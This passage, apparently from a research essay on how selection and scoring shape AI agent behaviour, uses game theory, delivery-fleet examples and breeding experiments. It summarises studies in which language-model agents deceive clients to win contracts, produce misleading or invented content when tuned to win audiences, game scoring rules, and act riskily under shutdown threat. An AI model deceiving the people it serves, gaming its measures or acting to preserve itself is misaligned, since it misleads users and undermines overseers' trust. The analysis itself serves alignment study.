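| Selfish agent | Agent 2, partner −1 | Agent 0, partner 0 |

If the partner can see the agent's type, it does best by giving a signal to a reciprocating agent and nothing to a selfish one. The reciprocating agent then scores 1 and the selfish agent scores 0, so selecting on individual score favours the agent whose preference commits it to reciprocating.

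If the partner can't see an agent's type, it has to treat both types alike. When the partner gives a signal, a selfish agent scores 2 and a reciprocating one scores 1, and when it gives nothing, both score 0. A partner that knows only the share q of reciprocating agents expects 2q − 1 from giving a signal, so it gives one if more than half of the agents reciprocate. But selfish agents then score more and become more common, until partners stop giving signals.

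### What others can observe

According to *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), a general analysis by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that agents who maximise their own payoff prevail if preferences are private and agents meet at random. In the game studied in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023), two players bid in turn for shares of a prize of uncertain size, and both get nothing if the bids add up to more than the prize. Players who dislike unequal shares bid less, so agreement fails less often and they earn more on average than players who care only about their own share. Even slight uncertainty about the opponent's type overturns this result.

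An outcome is normally stable under selection if each player would lose by departing from it alone. But the 2007 analysis found that such an outcome can become unstable if players sometimes see their opponent's preferences in full, however rarely this happens. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that these outcomes remain stable if the information players receive is almost worthless, however often they receive it.

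The trading example shows why these cases can differ. Suppose the partner learns the agent's true type 10% of the time and otherwise learns nothing. While reciprocating agents are rare, partners give signals only to agents they recognise as reciprocating. A reciprocating agent then averages 0.1 and a selfish agent gets 0, so the reciprocating type spreads. Once it makes up more than half of the population, partners also give signals to agents they can't identify. Selfish agents then average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and reciprocating agents get 1, which pushes the share of reciprocating agents back towards one half.

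Suppose instead that the partner always receives a hint about the agent's type, but the hint is right only 55% of the time. Acting on a favourable hint is worthwhile only if 0.55q > 0.45(1 − q), that is, if more than 45% of agents already reciprocate. When reciprocating agents are rare, a partner who sees a favourable hint still concludes that the agent is probably selfish, so a reciprocating agent gets no signals and has no advantage.

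Visibility also creates a reason to deceive. A selfish agent that passes for a reciprocating one gets 2, more than an honest agent of either type. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that results based on visible preferences may fail when such mimics appear, and models how preferences evolve together with the abilities to conceal and detect them. AI agents may be able to show each other their prompts or code, but this would help only if each could check that the other really runs on what it shows.

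A preference that others can see may also benefit its holder even if it isn't kind. Alger and Weibull give the example of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. If everyone knows the managers' contracts, a manager paid for sales as well as profits earns more profit than one paid for profits alone. The usual explanation is that rivals expect this manager to produce more and so produce less themselves. Alger and Weibull note that spite can also be an advantage when others know about it.

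Visible preferences may also affect who meets whom. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that if preferences determine both whom agents choose as partners and how they treat them, neither selfish nor efficient preferences are certain to prevail.

### Private preferences and assortment

Selection can favour unselfish preferences that nobody sees if agents tend to meet others with the same preferences. Alger and Weibull consider agents who give some weight to their own payoff and some to what they would get if their partner acted as they do. If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, such an agent maximises

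(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is its degree of morality. Purely selfish agents have κ = 0. Agents with κ = 1 choose whatever would bring the highest payoff if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull call agents of this family *Homo moralis*.

In the donation game, let the agent cooperate with probability x and its partner with probability y. Then π(x, y) is by − cx and π(x, x) is (b − c)x. The slope of the agent's objective with respect to x is

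−(1 − κ)c + κ(b − c) = κb − c

so the agent cooperates if κb is greater than c. With b = 2 and c = 1, it needs a degree of morality above one half.

Alger and Weibull prove that the stable degree of morality, κ, equals the degree of assortment when the alternative type is rare. That is r in the earlier model of assortment, and substituting it for κ gives the same condition for cooperation, br > c. The difference is that agents now cooperate by pursuing an objective instead of following a fixed behaviour. When agents meet at random, r is 0, so selection favours pure self-interest, as Dekel and colleagues also found.

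In the donation game, these agents make the same choice as an altruist that weights its partner's payoff by κ, but they are not altruists in the usual sense. Suppose two agents each choose standard A or standard B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If its partner has chosen B, an altruist also chooses B, because this helps both of them. An agent with κ = 1 still chooses A, because that would be best if everyone chose it, so both get nothing.

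The fairness-minded learners in the two-timescale model met partners at random and did not announce their objectives, yet selection favoured them. This is consistent with the results for private preferences, because their partners had many learning steps in which to respond to how the fairness-minded strategy rewarded cooperation, and so did not need to know the objective behind it. In a one-shot game with invisible types, the partner cannot learn to respond in this way. In most models of preference evolution, agents also play an equilibrium from the start, whereas McAvoy and colleagues study which equilibrium the agents find. The mutual cooperation that fairness-minded learners reach would also be stable between selfish agents, but selfish agents seldom find it.

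### Evaluation length in training

The results suggest that developers who score interacting agents early will tend to favour those that quickly exploit others, and that longer evaluations may reverse this. This is an inference from two-player games, since McAvoy and colleagues did not train neural networks or language models.

Suppose the trading firm compares two programs that learn while they trade. The first exploits its partner for a profit of 1 a week, but after two weeks the partner stops dealing with it and it earns nothing. The second loses 0.5 a week for four weeks while its partner learns to return favours, and then earns 1 a week. After four weeks, the first program has made 2 and the second has lost 2. They are level after eight weeks, and the second is ahead from then on. A firm that closes the least profitable accounts every month would remove the second program just before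 it started making a profit.

Here the score is total profit, so early losses still count. In the model by McAvoy and colleagues, the score is the payoff agents reach after n learning steps, which favours slow starters more than total profit does. A developer who wants to know how well agents perform after learning could likewise score them only on the final part of an evaluation.

Each learning step compares two strategies by their exact payoffs over a repeated game that lasts about 1,000 rounds on average, so the thresholds of 20 and 60 steps do not translate into a number of training updates or episodes. Longer games alone would not have the same effect as adding learning steps, because the partner has to revise its strategy during the evaluation. If the developer freezes the agents' weights and they cannot adapt in any other way, a longer test only measures the same behaviour more accurately.

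Testing agents with partners that never learn would favour selfish learning. An agent can't change such a partner's strategy, so it scores best by maximising its own payoff against that strategy. McAvoy and colleagues show how a concern for fairness can reduce a player's earnings against such partners. They re-analysed an experiment in which 60 people played a prisoner's dilemma against computer programs with fixed strategies. Cooperating in every round earned a player the most money against every program, but against a strongly extortionate one it also left the player far behind the program.

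At the start, people cooperated about 31% of the time with both this extortionate program and a strongly generous one. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program and 33% with the extortionate one, though the financial incentive to cooperate was the same. In simulations, fairness-minded learners also failed to cooperate fully with the extortionate program, while selfish learners came to cooperate equally with both. Selecting learning rules by the money they earned against the extortionate program would therefore have favoured the selfish ones.

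Partners also have to stay together long enough. In the model, each pair starts with new random strategies and learns until it is scored. In population-based training, a copied agent instead starts with behaviour its predecessor learned with other partners. Copying might therefore preserve a cooperative strategy or an exploitative one, and the model does not show which.

In the simulations described earlier, large populations of selfish learners that changed partners came to cooperate. McAvoy and colleagues got a similar result when those agents learned by trying random changes instead of following a gradient. A fairness-minded rule may therefore have much less to gain in such populations.

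McAvoy and colleagues caution that two-player games cannot represent all the interactions in which learning matters. In a larger group, each agent has less influence on the others, and withholding cooperation from a defector also punishes everyone else. Their rule treats equal payoffs as fair, which is unsuitable when one agent's help is worth more than the other's. However, a modified version worked well in a donation game with this inequality.

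They also chose the tolerance σ separately for each game, usually the value with which the fairness-minded learner earned the most against selfish partners. A single value of 0.25 gave qualitatively similar results, so the main finding does not depend on this tuning. To decide how long to wait before scoring such a rule, a developer would still have to check how quickly it works on a real task.

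## Harm without an exploiter, and the relation to specification gaming

Selection sometimes spreads harmful behaviour because agents exploit a badly chosen score. But an accurate score can also favour harm, and harm can spread when no agent exploits anything. A developer who confuses these cases may fix the wrong thing.

### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, an agent scores well on a stated measure without serving the measure's purpose. Pilgrim and colleagues treat it as a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that optimising a proxy (an easier-to-measure stand-in for what somebody actually wants) can weaken its link with that goal.

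Suppose agents drive a company's ten delivery vans, one per van, and the company copies the agents that deliver the most parcels. Some agents are faster than others, and some wait between jobs in the depot's only loading bay. An agent that waits there delivers one extra parcel an hour, but it delays the other nine, which together deliver three fewer. The table leaves out any deliveries an agent loses because other agents block the bay.

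| | Own deliveries per hour | Net addition to the fleet's deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Fast agent that keeps the bay clear | 12 | 12 |
| Slow agent that blocks the bay | 9 | 6 |
| Fast agent that blocks the bay | 13 | 10 |

As long as agents differ a lot in speed, an agent's own deliveries are a good proxy for what it adds to the fleet. Copying the top scorers replaces slow blockers with fast agents, and the fleet delivers more. Once every agent is fast, the only difference left is blocking, so the top scorers are the agents that add least. The company still uses the same measure, but selection has removed the variation in speed that made it useful.

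A high correlation between proxy and goal offers limited protection against deception. In simulations by Eicher (2026), deceptive beliefs could take over a population of models even when the correlation between test accuracy and true value was 0.8. Only a combination of improving evaluators, adaptive tests and mutation significantly reduced deception while preserving alignment. Harris finds that selection favours deception along with capability if deceiving human evaluators increases fitness.

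### Three reasons for a blocked loading bay

Blocking might spread because the score does not measure what the company wants. Suppose the company scores each agent by the minutes its van spends in the loading bay, assuming that a van in the bay is loading parcels. An agent that parks there all day gets the top score and delivers nothing. This would happen even with a single van, so it does not depend on how agents affect one another. The company can fix it by counting delivered parcels instead.

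Blocking might also spread because the agents work for principals (the people or organisations they act for) whose interests conflict. Suppose ten shops share the depot and own one van each, and each shop keeps whichever agent delivers most of its own parcels. If only one agent blocks, its shop gets 13 deliveries an hour instead of 12. That is what the shop wanted, so it has no reason to change its score. If all ten agents block, each gains 1 delivery an hour from its own blocking and loses 3 from the others' blocking, so every shop gets 10. The shops would all benefit from a rule against blocking, or from a waiting charge that exceeds the value of one delivery an hour, but no shop benefits from giving up blocking on its own.

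In the remaining case, one company owns all ten vans and wants the highest total, but copies agents according to their own deliveries. If one agent blocks, it delivers 13 parcels an hour and the other nine deliver about 11.7 each. The blocker ranks first, although the total has fallen from 120 to 118. Every parcel counted reached a customer, and the ten scores add up to the total the company cares about. The company's mistake is to credit each agent with only its own part of that total. Because it owns the whole fleet, it can change this without anyone's agreement, for example by crediting groups of agents, which the next section examines.

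Running one van alone would reveal a misstated score, because the agent would still score well without delivering anything. It would not reveal a conflict between shops, or a company that scores its agents individually, because a single van has no other van to block.

### Correct for the shop, gaming for the company

We can't tell from an agent's conduct alone whether it is specification gaming, because that also depends on what the person who chose the score wanted. An agent that blocks for a shop and one that blocks for the owner of the whole fleet could run the same code, wait in the same bay and get the same score. The shop's agent did its job correctly, because the shop wanted more of its own parcels delivered and got them. The company wanted a higher total, and its agent reached the top of the ranking by lowering that total, which fits the definition of gaming.

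For a designer with a joint goal, selection for selfish conduct is specification gaming, but calling it that can suggest the wrong fix. Designers often respond to gaming by making a measure more accurate or harder to fake, and a perfect count of each agent's deliveries would still favour blocking. Gaming can also occur without selfish conduct. An agent that parks all day in a bay nobody else uses cheats its owner but harms no other agent.

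The word "gaming" can also mislead, because it suggests an agent that looks for a loophole. Selection can spread blocking even if no agent looks for one, just as it spread buying ahead of orders in the trading firm.

### Two markets and a control

The clearest experimental case of harm without an exploiter is the market in which agents stopped showing their working and got most answers wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues compared it with two other conditions, running each of the three ten times.

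All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off. Each run started with twenty prompts, all rewordings of one plain instruction to answer arithmetic problems. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, involving the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. Agents in both markets started with 1,000 units and were paid 100 per answer. The market described earlier charged 1 unit per token, while the second instead charged 500 for a wrong answer.

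The third condition, which Pilgrim and colleagues call neutral, had no money and no selection. Each round, the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded the prompts had access to the payment rule in either market.

| | Charge for errors | Charge for tokens | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 on average | 1.99 on average | 2 |
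| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founders with descendants at the end | 5.1 of 20 | 1.3 of 20 | 6.7 of 20 |

Agents in the two markets lost about the same amount at the start. With a fine of 500 per error, an agent has to be right 80% of the time to break even, and one that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units a round on average. With a charge per token, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and one that writes 309 loses 209. By the end, the average agent made a profit of 70 a round in the market that fined errors but still lost 60 in the market that charged per token. This helps explain why bankruptcies were so much more common in the market that charged per token.

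When errors were heavily penalised, the surviving prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", and when token use was heavily penalised, one included "Do not write a single word".

### Correlated traits

No payment in the token market depended on accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed. The reason is that accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which means that selecting on one also moves the other. The Price equation shows how this works. Let t be an agent's token use and a its accuracy. Suppose relative fitness falls steadily as token use rises and depends on nothing else:

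w = 1 − k(t − t̄)

Here t̄ is the population's average token use and k is a positive number that measures how strongly selection favours brevity. The selection part of the change in average accuracy is then

Cov(w, a) = −k · Cov(t, a)

If agents that write more are also more accurate, the covariance on the right is positive and selection for brevity lowers accuracy, even though a does not appear in the formula for fitness. If token use and accuracy were uncorrelated, selection for brevity would not change accuracy.

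Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82, so a linear fit on token use accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in accuracy. The correlation was 0.82 in the market that fined errors, 0.81 in the token market and 0.78 in the neutral condition. Because it also appeared in the neutral condition, which had no selection, Pilgrim and colleagues attribute it to the model itself.

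The experimenters chose arithmetic because this correlation was well known. Other correlations may be harder to anticipate. Pilgrim and colleagues mention work in which training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated tasks, and work in which optimising for human approval made models more flattering and less accurate.

In the delivery fleet, correlated traits could produce blocking that brings the blocker no extra parcels. If the company charges each agent for fuel, the most economical agents may be those that stop wherever they finish a job, often in front of the bay. The company could distinguish this from blocking for gain by having a guard move idle vans out of the way. An agent that only saves fuel would score as well as before, but one that blocked to get the next parcel would lose its advantage.

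### What the neutral condition adds

Accuracy rose by 57 points between the first and last rounds in the market that fined errors, but selection may not have caused all of that rise. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where no prompt had an advantage. Although the neutral rise was not statistically significant, the rewording may have caused some of it.

Comparing final rounds is therefore safer. Agents in the market that fined errors ended 27 points above the neutral condition, and agents in the token market ended 57 points below it. On this comparison, the effect of selection is about half the before-and-after figure in the first market and about twice that figure in the token market, where rewording may have partly offset selection. These estimates are approximate, since rewording might affect a prompt that demands silence differently from a plain one.

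Token use rose from 312 to 443 when errors were expensive, but the same comparison shows no significant difference between the final figure and the neutral condition's 383. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection and leave the rise in token use unexplained.

### Individual scoring and unpunished errors

The experiment provides good evidence that selection can produce harmful behaviour without intent, because the agents did not know the payment rule and so could not have planned for it. It is much weaker evidence about individual scoring, because these agents could not affect one another; the harm fell on customers, whom the simulation did not include.

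Scoring agents as a group would not have prevented the harm. If the experimenters had pooled the profits of each population of twenty and copied the most profitable populations, shorter answers would still have raised the score, and wrong answers would still have cost nothing. And when the market did fine errors, individual scoring made agents more accurate. The harm therefore came from the lack of a fine for errors.

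If the person who set up such a market wanted correct answers, the payment rule did not match that goal. The agents were not exploiters, because they had no stated measure to exploit, but the rule is still defective and the remedy is the same: charge agents for errors.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both traits. To isolate the effect of individual scoring, the agents would also have to affect one another. For example, each agent could build on another's answer, so that a careless answer saved tokens for the agent that wrote it but led to a fine for the next agent. Running this market once with individual profits and once with pooled profits would show whether the scoring made the difference. Other models would also be worth testing, since the original experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and a pilot had guided the choice of population size, number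 of rounds and rewording instruction.

### Models tuned to win an audience

The customers in that market did not influence which agents survived, but in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) an audience did the selecting. El and Zou tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts.

1. The model reads a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and writes two messages about it. Its instructions are to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.
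2. Twenty simulated readers choose between the messages. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, with a different short biography for each.
3. Under one method, training makes the model more likely to produce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. A second method also trains the model to predict the readers' comments.
4. After one pass through 1,024 items, the tuned model competes with the untuned one on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o then checks the messages for several kinds of harmful content.

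The tuned models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of these contests. Harmful messages became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for three of the five types.

| | Before tuning | Tuned on winning messages | Tuned on messages and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
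| Llama, misleading sales pitches | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, populist campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama, populist campaign statements | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, invented figures in posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama, invented figures in posts | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

An invented figure could be a small change. For example, one post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Invented figures became 189% more common in Qwen's posts but less common in Llama's, although Llama's posts won more readers.

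The relative increases that El and Zou emphasise can make small changes look large. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57%, but only from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, and its share of wins in sales hardly changed. El and Zou also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of tuning Llama. The method that gained 6.3 points raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the one that raised it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points.

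A repeat of the experiment described readers only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area, instead of giving each a biography. Tuning again helped the models win. Misleading pitches rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. The link between winning and harm therefore depends on the audience and the type of harm.

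Human participants also found the tuned messages more appealing, preferring product descriptions from a tuned Llama model in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The analysis treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 25, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result. The test did not measure whether the descriptions misled anyone.

The only control was the untuned model. A model tuned on randomly picked messages, as a counterpart to the neutral condition, would show how much of the change came from training a model on its own output. Another useful control would be an audience that could check the source. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the harm.

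Whether the tuned model is gaming its specification depends on what the seller wants. If the seller wants only sales, the model is doing its job correctly, and the conflict is between the seller and buyers. If the seller also wants the model to obey the instruction to stay faithful, readers' votes are an inaccurate measure of what the seller wants, and the model is gaming them. In both cases, the harm that El and Zou measured falls on readers. They did not test whether tuning makes a model harm competing sellers.

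### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agents have access to the criterion for success, unlike those in the arithmetic market. Two agents compete for a contract, each with a private profile of its real costs, abilities and deadlines. Neither agent fits the contract perfectly. In one example, only the first bidder is cheap enough and only the second could meet the deadline. A client, played by GPT-4o, receives only the bidders' claims, and a second copy of GPT-4o compares those claims with the profiles.

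After a session, one bidder learns whether it won, reflects on why and rewrites its own instructions. It does this only once. The experimenters don't copy or discard any agents, so any change comes from an agent reasoning about its own result.

They tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Preview, in 50 scenarios. The results below are for instructions that did not mention deception.

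| Range across the six models | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns with a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |

Deception was already present in at least 84% of sessions before any agent had adapted, although Ying and colleagues conclude that it emerges as agents adapt to competition. Their data support a more modest finding, that the rewriting made false claims more frequent within sessions, by 12 to 20 percentage points depending on the model.

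The gain in wins is harder to interpret. The client is told to name one of two bidders, so bidders should win half of their sessions on average. But in the single-proposal tests used as the baseline, no model won more than 12% of its sessions in either position. Perhaps the client often rejected both bids. Until that is clear, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In a smaller comparison, with ten scenarios and three models, the experimenters steered the rewriting by advising some agents to win honestly and encouraging others to deceive. All the agents' instructions allowed deception. With the honest advice, Gemini won every session and made false claims in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% without advice. But with the same advice, Gemini and Kimi K2 made more separate false claims per session than agents without advice, about 5.3 compared with 3.7.

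Agents encouraged to deceive also developed strategies that worked better in new settings. Qwen rewrote its instructions for one scenario and then competed in nine others. It won in all nine when it had been encouraged to deceive, and in two-thirds of them when it had received the honest advice. That advice warned that getting caught would ruin a bidder's reputation, but the client decided from the transcript alone and never discovered a lie. The result might differ in a simulation where clients learned the truth and could later refuse the same bidder.

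This study also lacks a counterpart to the neutral condition. Even the agents without advice learned their result and were asked to improve their strategy to maximise their utility. A neutral control group would rewrite its instructions without learning its result or receiving this request. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but testing this would require a population in which rare honest bidders compete with deceivers to be copied.

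These bidders can fairly be called exploiters. In their reflections, agents often explicitly chose to deceive, and Gemini did so in 80% of turns when it received no advice. Lying served the goal the bidder was given, which was to win the contract for its owner. From the client's perspective, the same lie was specification gaming, because the client wanted a capable supplier but could judge bidders only by their claims.

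### Changes that need no selection

Language models may change their behaviour as soon as a prompt describes a harsher situation. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed sixteen agents on a grid where they had to gather food, and varied how much each consumed per turn. All ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and received no advice on strategy. When consumption rose from 4 to 5 units, trades rose from 12 to 29, although both games lasted 60 turns and each left two survivors. At 7 units, the agents starved so quickly that they completed only 8 trades.

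Starvation removed agents, but no agent was copied or trained and every game started afresh, so inherited strategies cannot explain the differences. Most settings were run only once, so the exact numbers mean little. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), another example without copying, collects 1,000 test cases in which models face pressures such as the threat of shutdown, and reports that risky behaviour is common in them.

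This makes the evidence harder to interpret for any population whose agents know how selection works. If the delivery company tells its agents that it will replace the slowest, they may start blocking the bay on the first day, before the company has replaced any of them.

To separate the two effects, the company could run four fleets. It would announce replacements in two of them, then replace agents in one of those two and one of the other two. If blocking appeared in the fleet with only an announcement, it would be a reaction to the prompt. If it spread in the fleet with only replacements, selection would be the cause, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, agents knew that the richest half would survive, and selection also took place, so both effects could have contributed to the result.

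## Scoring the group instead of the individual

If the delivery company credited every agent with the whole fleet's deliveries, an agent that blocked the loading bay would lower its own score along with everyone else's. Premise 3, that the score counts only the agent's own outcome, would then be false. Poultry breeders tried a similar change in the 1980s with hens that were killing each other.

### Muir's hens

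Hens that share a cage may peck out one another's feathers and sometimes kill and eat their cage-mates. A breeder who picks the best survivors from these cages may be picking the most aggressive birds. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain that breeding from such birds can reduce the survival of other hens and potentially of the entire population.

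*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. Muir put each sire family, the offspring of one cock, in a cage together and kept or rejected the family as a whole.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
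| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. The average hen survived twice as many days, while the laying rate rose by only about 30%. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line in one-bird cages, where 9.1% died in generation 6. The selected hens therefore survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens that lived alone and couldn't be pecked. But the comparison doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages by then, so better care might explain part of the improvement. It also doesn't show what would have happened if Muir had selected hens individually. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, write that the wider work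 on hens did compare group and individual selection, and that individually selected hens laid less, pecked more and died more often.

A quail experiment gives clearer evidence about the score itself. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime in growing rabbits* recounts how researchers selected two lines for weight at six weeks while restricting access to food. In one line, they scored each bird only on its genes' estimated effect on its own weight. After 23 rounds of selection, the birds were no heavier, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. In the other line, the score also included the estimated effect on cage-mates, and weight rose by 0.52 grams per hatch. The researchers selected individual birds in both lines, so the difference came from what the score included.

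### Relatives in the same cage

Muir's hens shared their cages with half-sisters, so a hen that did not peck was sparing relatives. Biologists disagree about whether to describe such results as group selection or as kin selection, in which genes spread because their carriers help relatives. West, Griffin and Gardner, in *Social semantics*, argue that kin selection gives models that are easier to work with, even for the examples David Sloan Wilson chose to illustrate group selection. Wilson and Wilson prefer multilevel selection, which tracks selection within groups and between groups separately. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, consider the two approaches complementary.

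Whatever the name, it is possible to calculate how much relatedness matters. Ellen and colleagues give each animal an effect A on its own outcome and an effect S on each of its n − 1 group mates. Its total effect is

T = A + (n − 1)S

For a cooperator in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, A is −1, S is 2 and T is 1. If breeders select animals on their own outcomes, the change in the population's average outcome is proportional to

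r · Var(T) + (1 − r) · Cov(A, T)

where r is the relatedness between group mates. With unrelated group mates, only the covariance remains. It is negative if the animals with the best effects on themselves do enough harm to others, and selecting for a higher outcome then lowers it. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which individual selection for larger populations of flour beetles made the populations smaller.

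In the quail, which lived in groups of sixteen, Var(A) was 24.6 but Var(T) was 222.6, so most of the heritable variation lay in how birds affected each other. Wade, Bijma and colleagues (2010) call this "hidden heritability" in *Group selection and social evolution in domesticated animals*. Cov(A, T) was only 6.6, so the expression above is 6.6 for unrelated cage-mates and 60.6 for half-siblings, about nine times as much, even if breeders select only on each bird's own weight.

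Muir and colleagues tested this by housing quail either with their sire family or with birds from sixteen different families. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed ones. The researchers used the same statistical method for both groups. But when relatives share a cage, that method also takes the group's performance into account, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of relatedness from that of a group score.

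Relatedness also helps group selection by making groups differ more. In a group of n unrelated members, individual differences mostly cancel out, so the variance between group averages is only 1/n of the variance between individuals. With relatedness r, that fraction rises to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. In groups of sixteen birds, it is 6% for unrelated birds and 30% for half-siblings. When each group consists of copies of one agent, cooperators already do better under individual scores. A group score therefore matters most in mixed groups, where it is also least informative about each member.

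### Selection within and between groups

In this example, two groups of equal size play the donation game, with b = 2, c = 1 and a base score of 2. Cooperators make up 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and agents meet at random within their own group. The process first copies every agent in proportion to its individual score.

| | Mostly cooperators | Mostly defectors | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
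| Cooperators before copying | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Cooperator's score | 2.8 | 1.2 | |
| Defector's score | 3.8 | 2.2 | |
| Mean score | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Group's share of all copies | 58% | 42% | |
| Cooperators after copying | 86.9% | 5.7% | 52.8% |

Cooperators lose share within both groups but gain share overall, because the more cooperative group leaves more copies. The Price equation splits the change in their overall share into two parts. Between groups, the mean score rises by b − c for each unit increase in the share of cooperators. The variance of that share between groups is 0.16, so selection between groups adds 1 × 0.16/2.5, or 6.4 percentage points. Within each group, cooperating lowers an agent's score by c and the variance is 0.09, so selection within groups subtracts 1 × 0.09/2.5, or 3.6 points. Overall, the share of cooperators rises by 2.8 points.

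Writing V_B for the variance between groups and V_W for the variance within them, cooperation spreads if

(b − c)V_B > cV_W

Rearranging gives br > c, where r = V_B/(V_B + V_W). In the example, r is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. A cooperator meets other cooperators 82% of the time and a defector meets them 18% of the time, a difference that is also 0.64. The group calculation gives the same answer here as the earlier one based on assortment, so the choice between kin selection and group selection can be partly a choice of how to do the calculation.

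This increase doesn't last. If the groups stay separate, the cooperators' overall share peaks at 57.2% after three rounds, then falls to 53.6% after five and 16.4% after ten. By then the originally cooperative group makes up 93% of the population, so selection between groups has little further effect, while defectors have kept spreading within that group.

Re-forming the groups can restore the differences between them. Randomly dividing everyone into two large groups would not do this, because both would contain about the same share of cooperators. Large groups differ again only if there is assortment, meaning that cooperators are grouped with other cooperators more often than they would be by chance.

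If the process instead scores each group as a whole, copies the better one unchanged and discards the other, cooperators make up 90% of the population after one round. Defectors gain no advantage within their group, because every member gets the same score. But the process also copies the defectors in the winning group, and the two groups are now identical, so further rounds can't raise cooperation.

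Drawing small groups at random can create new differences between them. Starting from 50% cooperators, copying groups in proportion to their mean scores raises the cooperators' share by about 5 percentage points per round if agents are in pairs, but by only 0.5 points if they are in groups of twenty.

Breeders can also combine individual and group scores. Suppose an agent's score is its own outcome plus g times its partner's. With random pairs, cooperating changes this score by gb − c, so when b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation spreads if g is above 0.5. If partners match with r = 0.25, the threshold falls to about 0.29. For their quail, Muir and colleagues estimate that putting 20% of the weight on the group would give nearly optimal results. They also favour a mixed score because copying whole families leads to inbreeding, which reduces the variation that later selection needs. A developer who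 keeps copying whole teams would lose variety in a similar way.

### Team reward and the idle member

A team reward is a group score used in training. Piche and colleagues' language models learned to share almost perfectly under a team reward, but this kind of reward does not distinguish agents that contribute from those that don't.

Suppose four agents can each put 1 into a pot, which the developer doubles and divides equally among them. An agent that contributes gets back 0.5 of its own contribution, so contributing lowers its payoff by 0.5. The group gets back 2, so its total payoff rises by 1. If three agents contribute and one does not, the pot doubles from 3 to 6, and all four agents receive 1.5.

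| | Each contributor | The idler |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Team reward | 3 | 3 |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 |

Ranking by own payoff puts the idler first, and ranking by team reward puts all four level. (The difference reward in the last row is explained below.)

An agent trained on team reward can still learn to contribute, because contributing raises the total by 1 on average. But the others' choices also change the total, which makes this effect harder to detect. If each of the other three agents contributes at random half the time, their choices alone give the total a standard deviation of 0.87. The agent then has to try each option about 6 times before the difference between the averages is twice its standard error. With 100 agents, the standard deviation is about 5, and the agent has to try each option about 200 times.

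### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each agent for the difference it makes. A difference reward is the group outcome minus what it would have been without the agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

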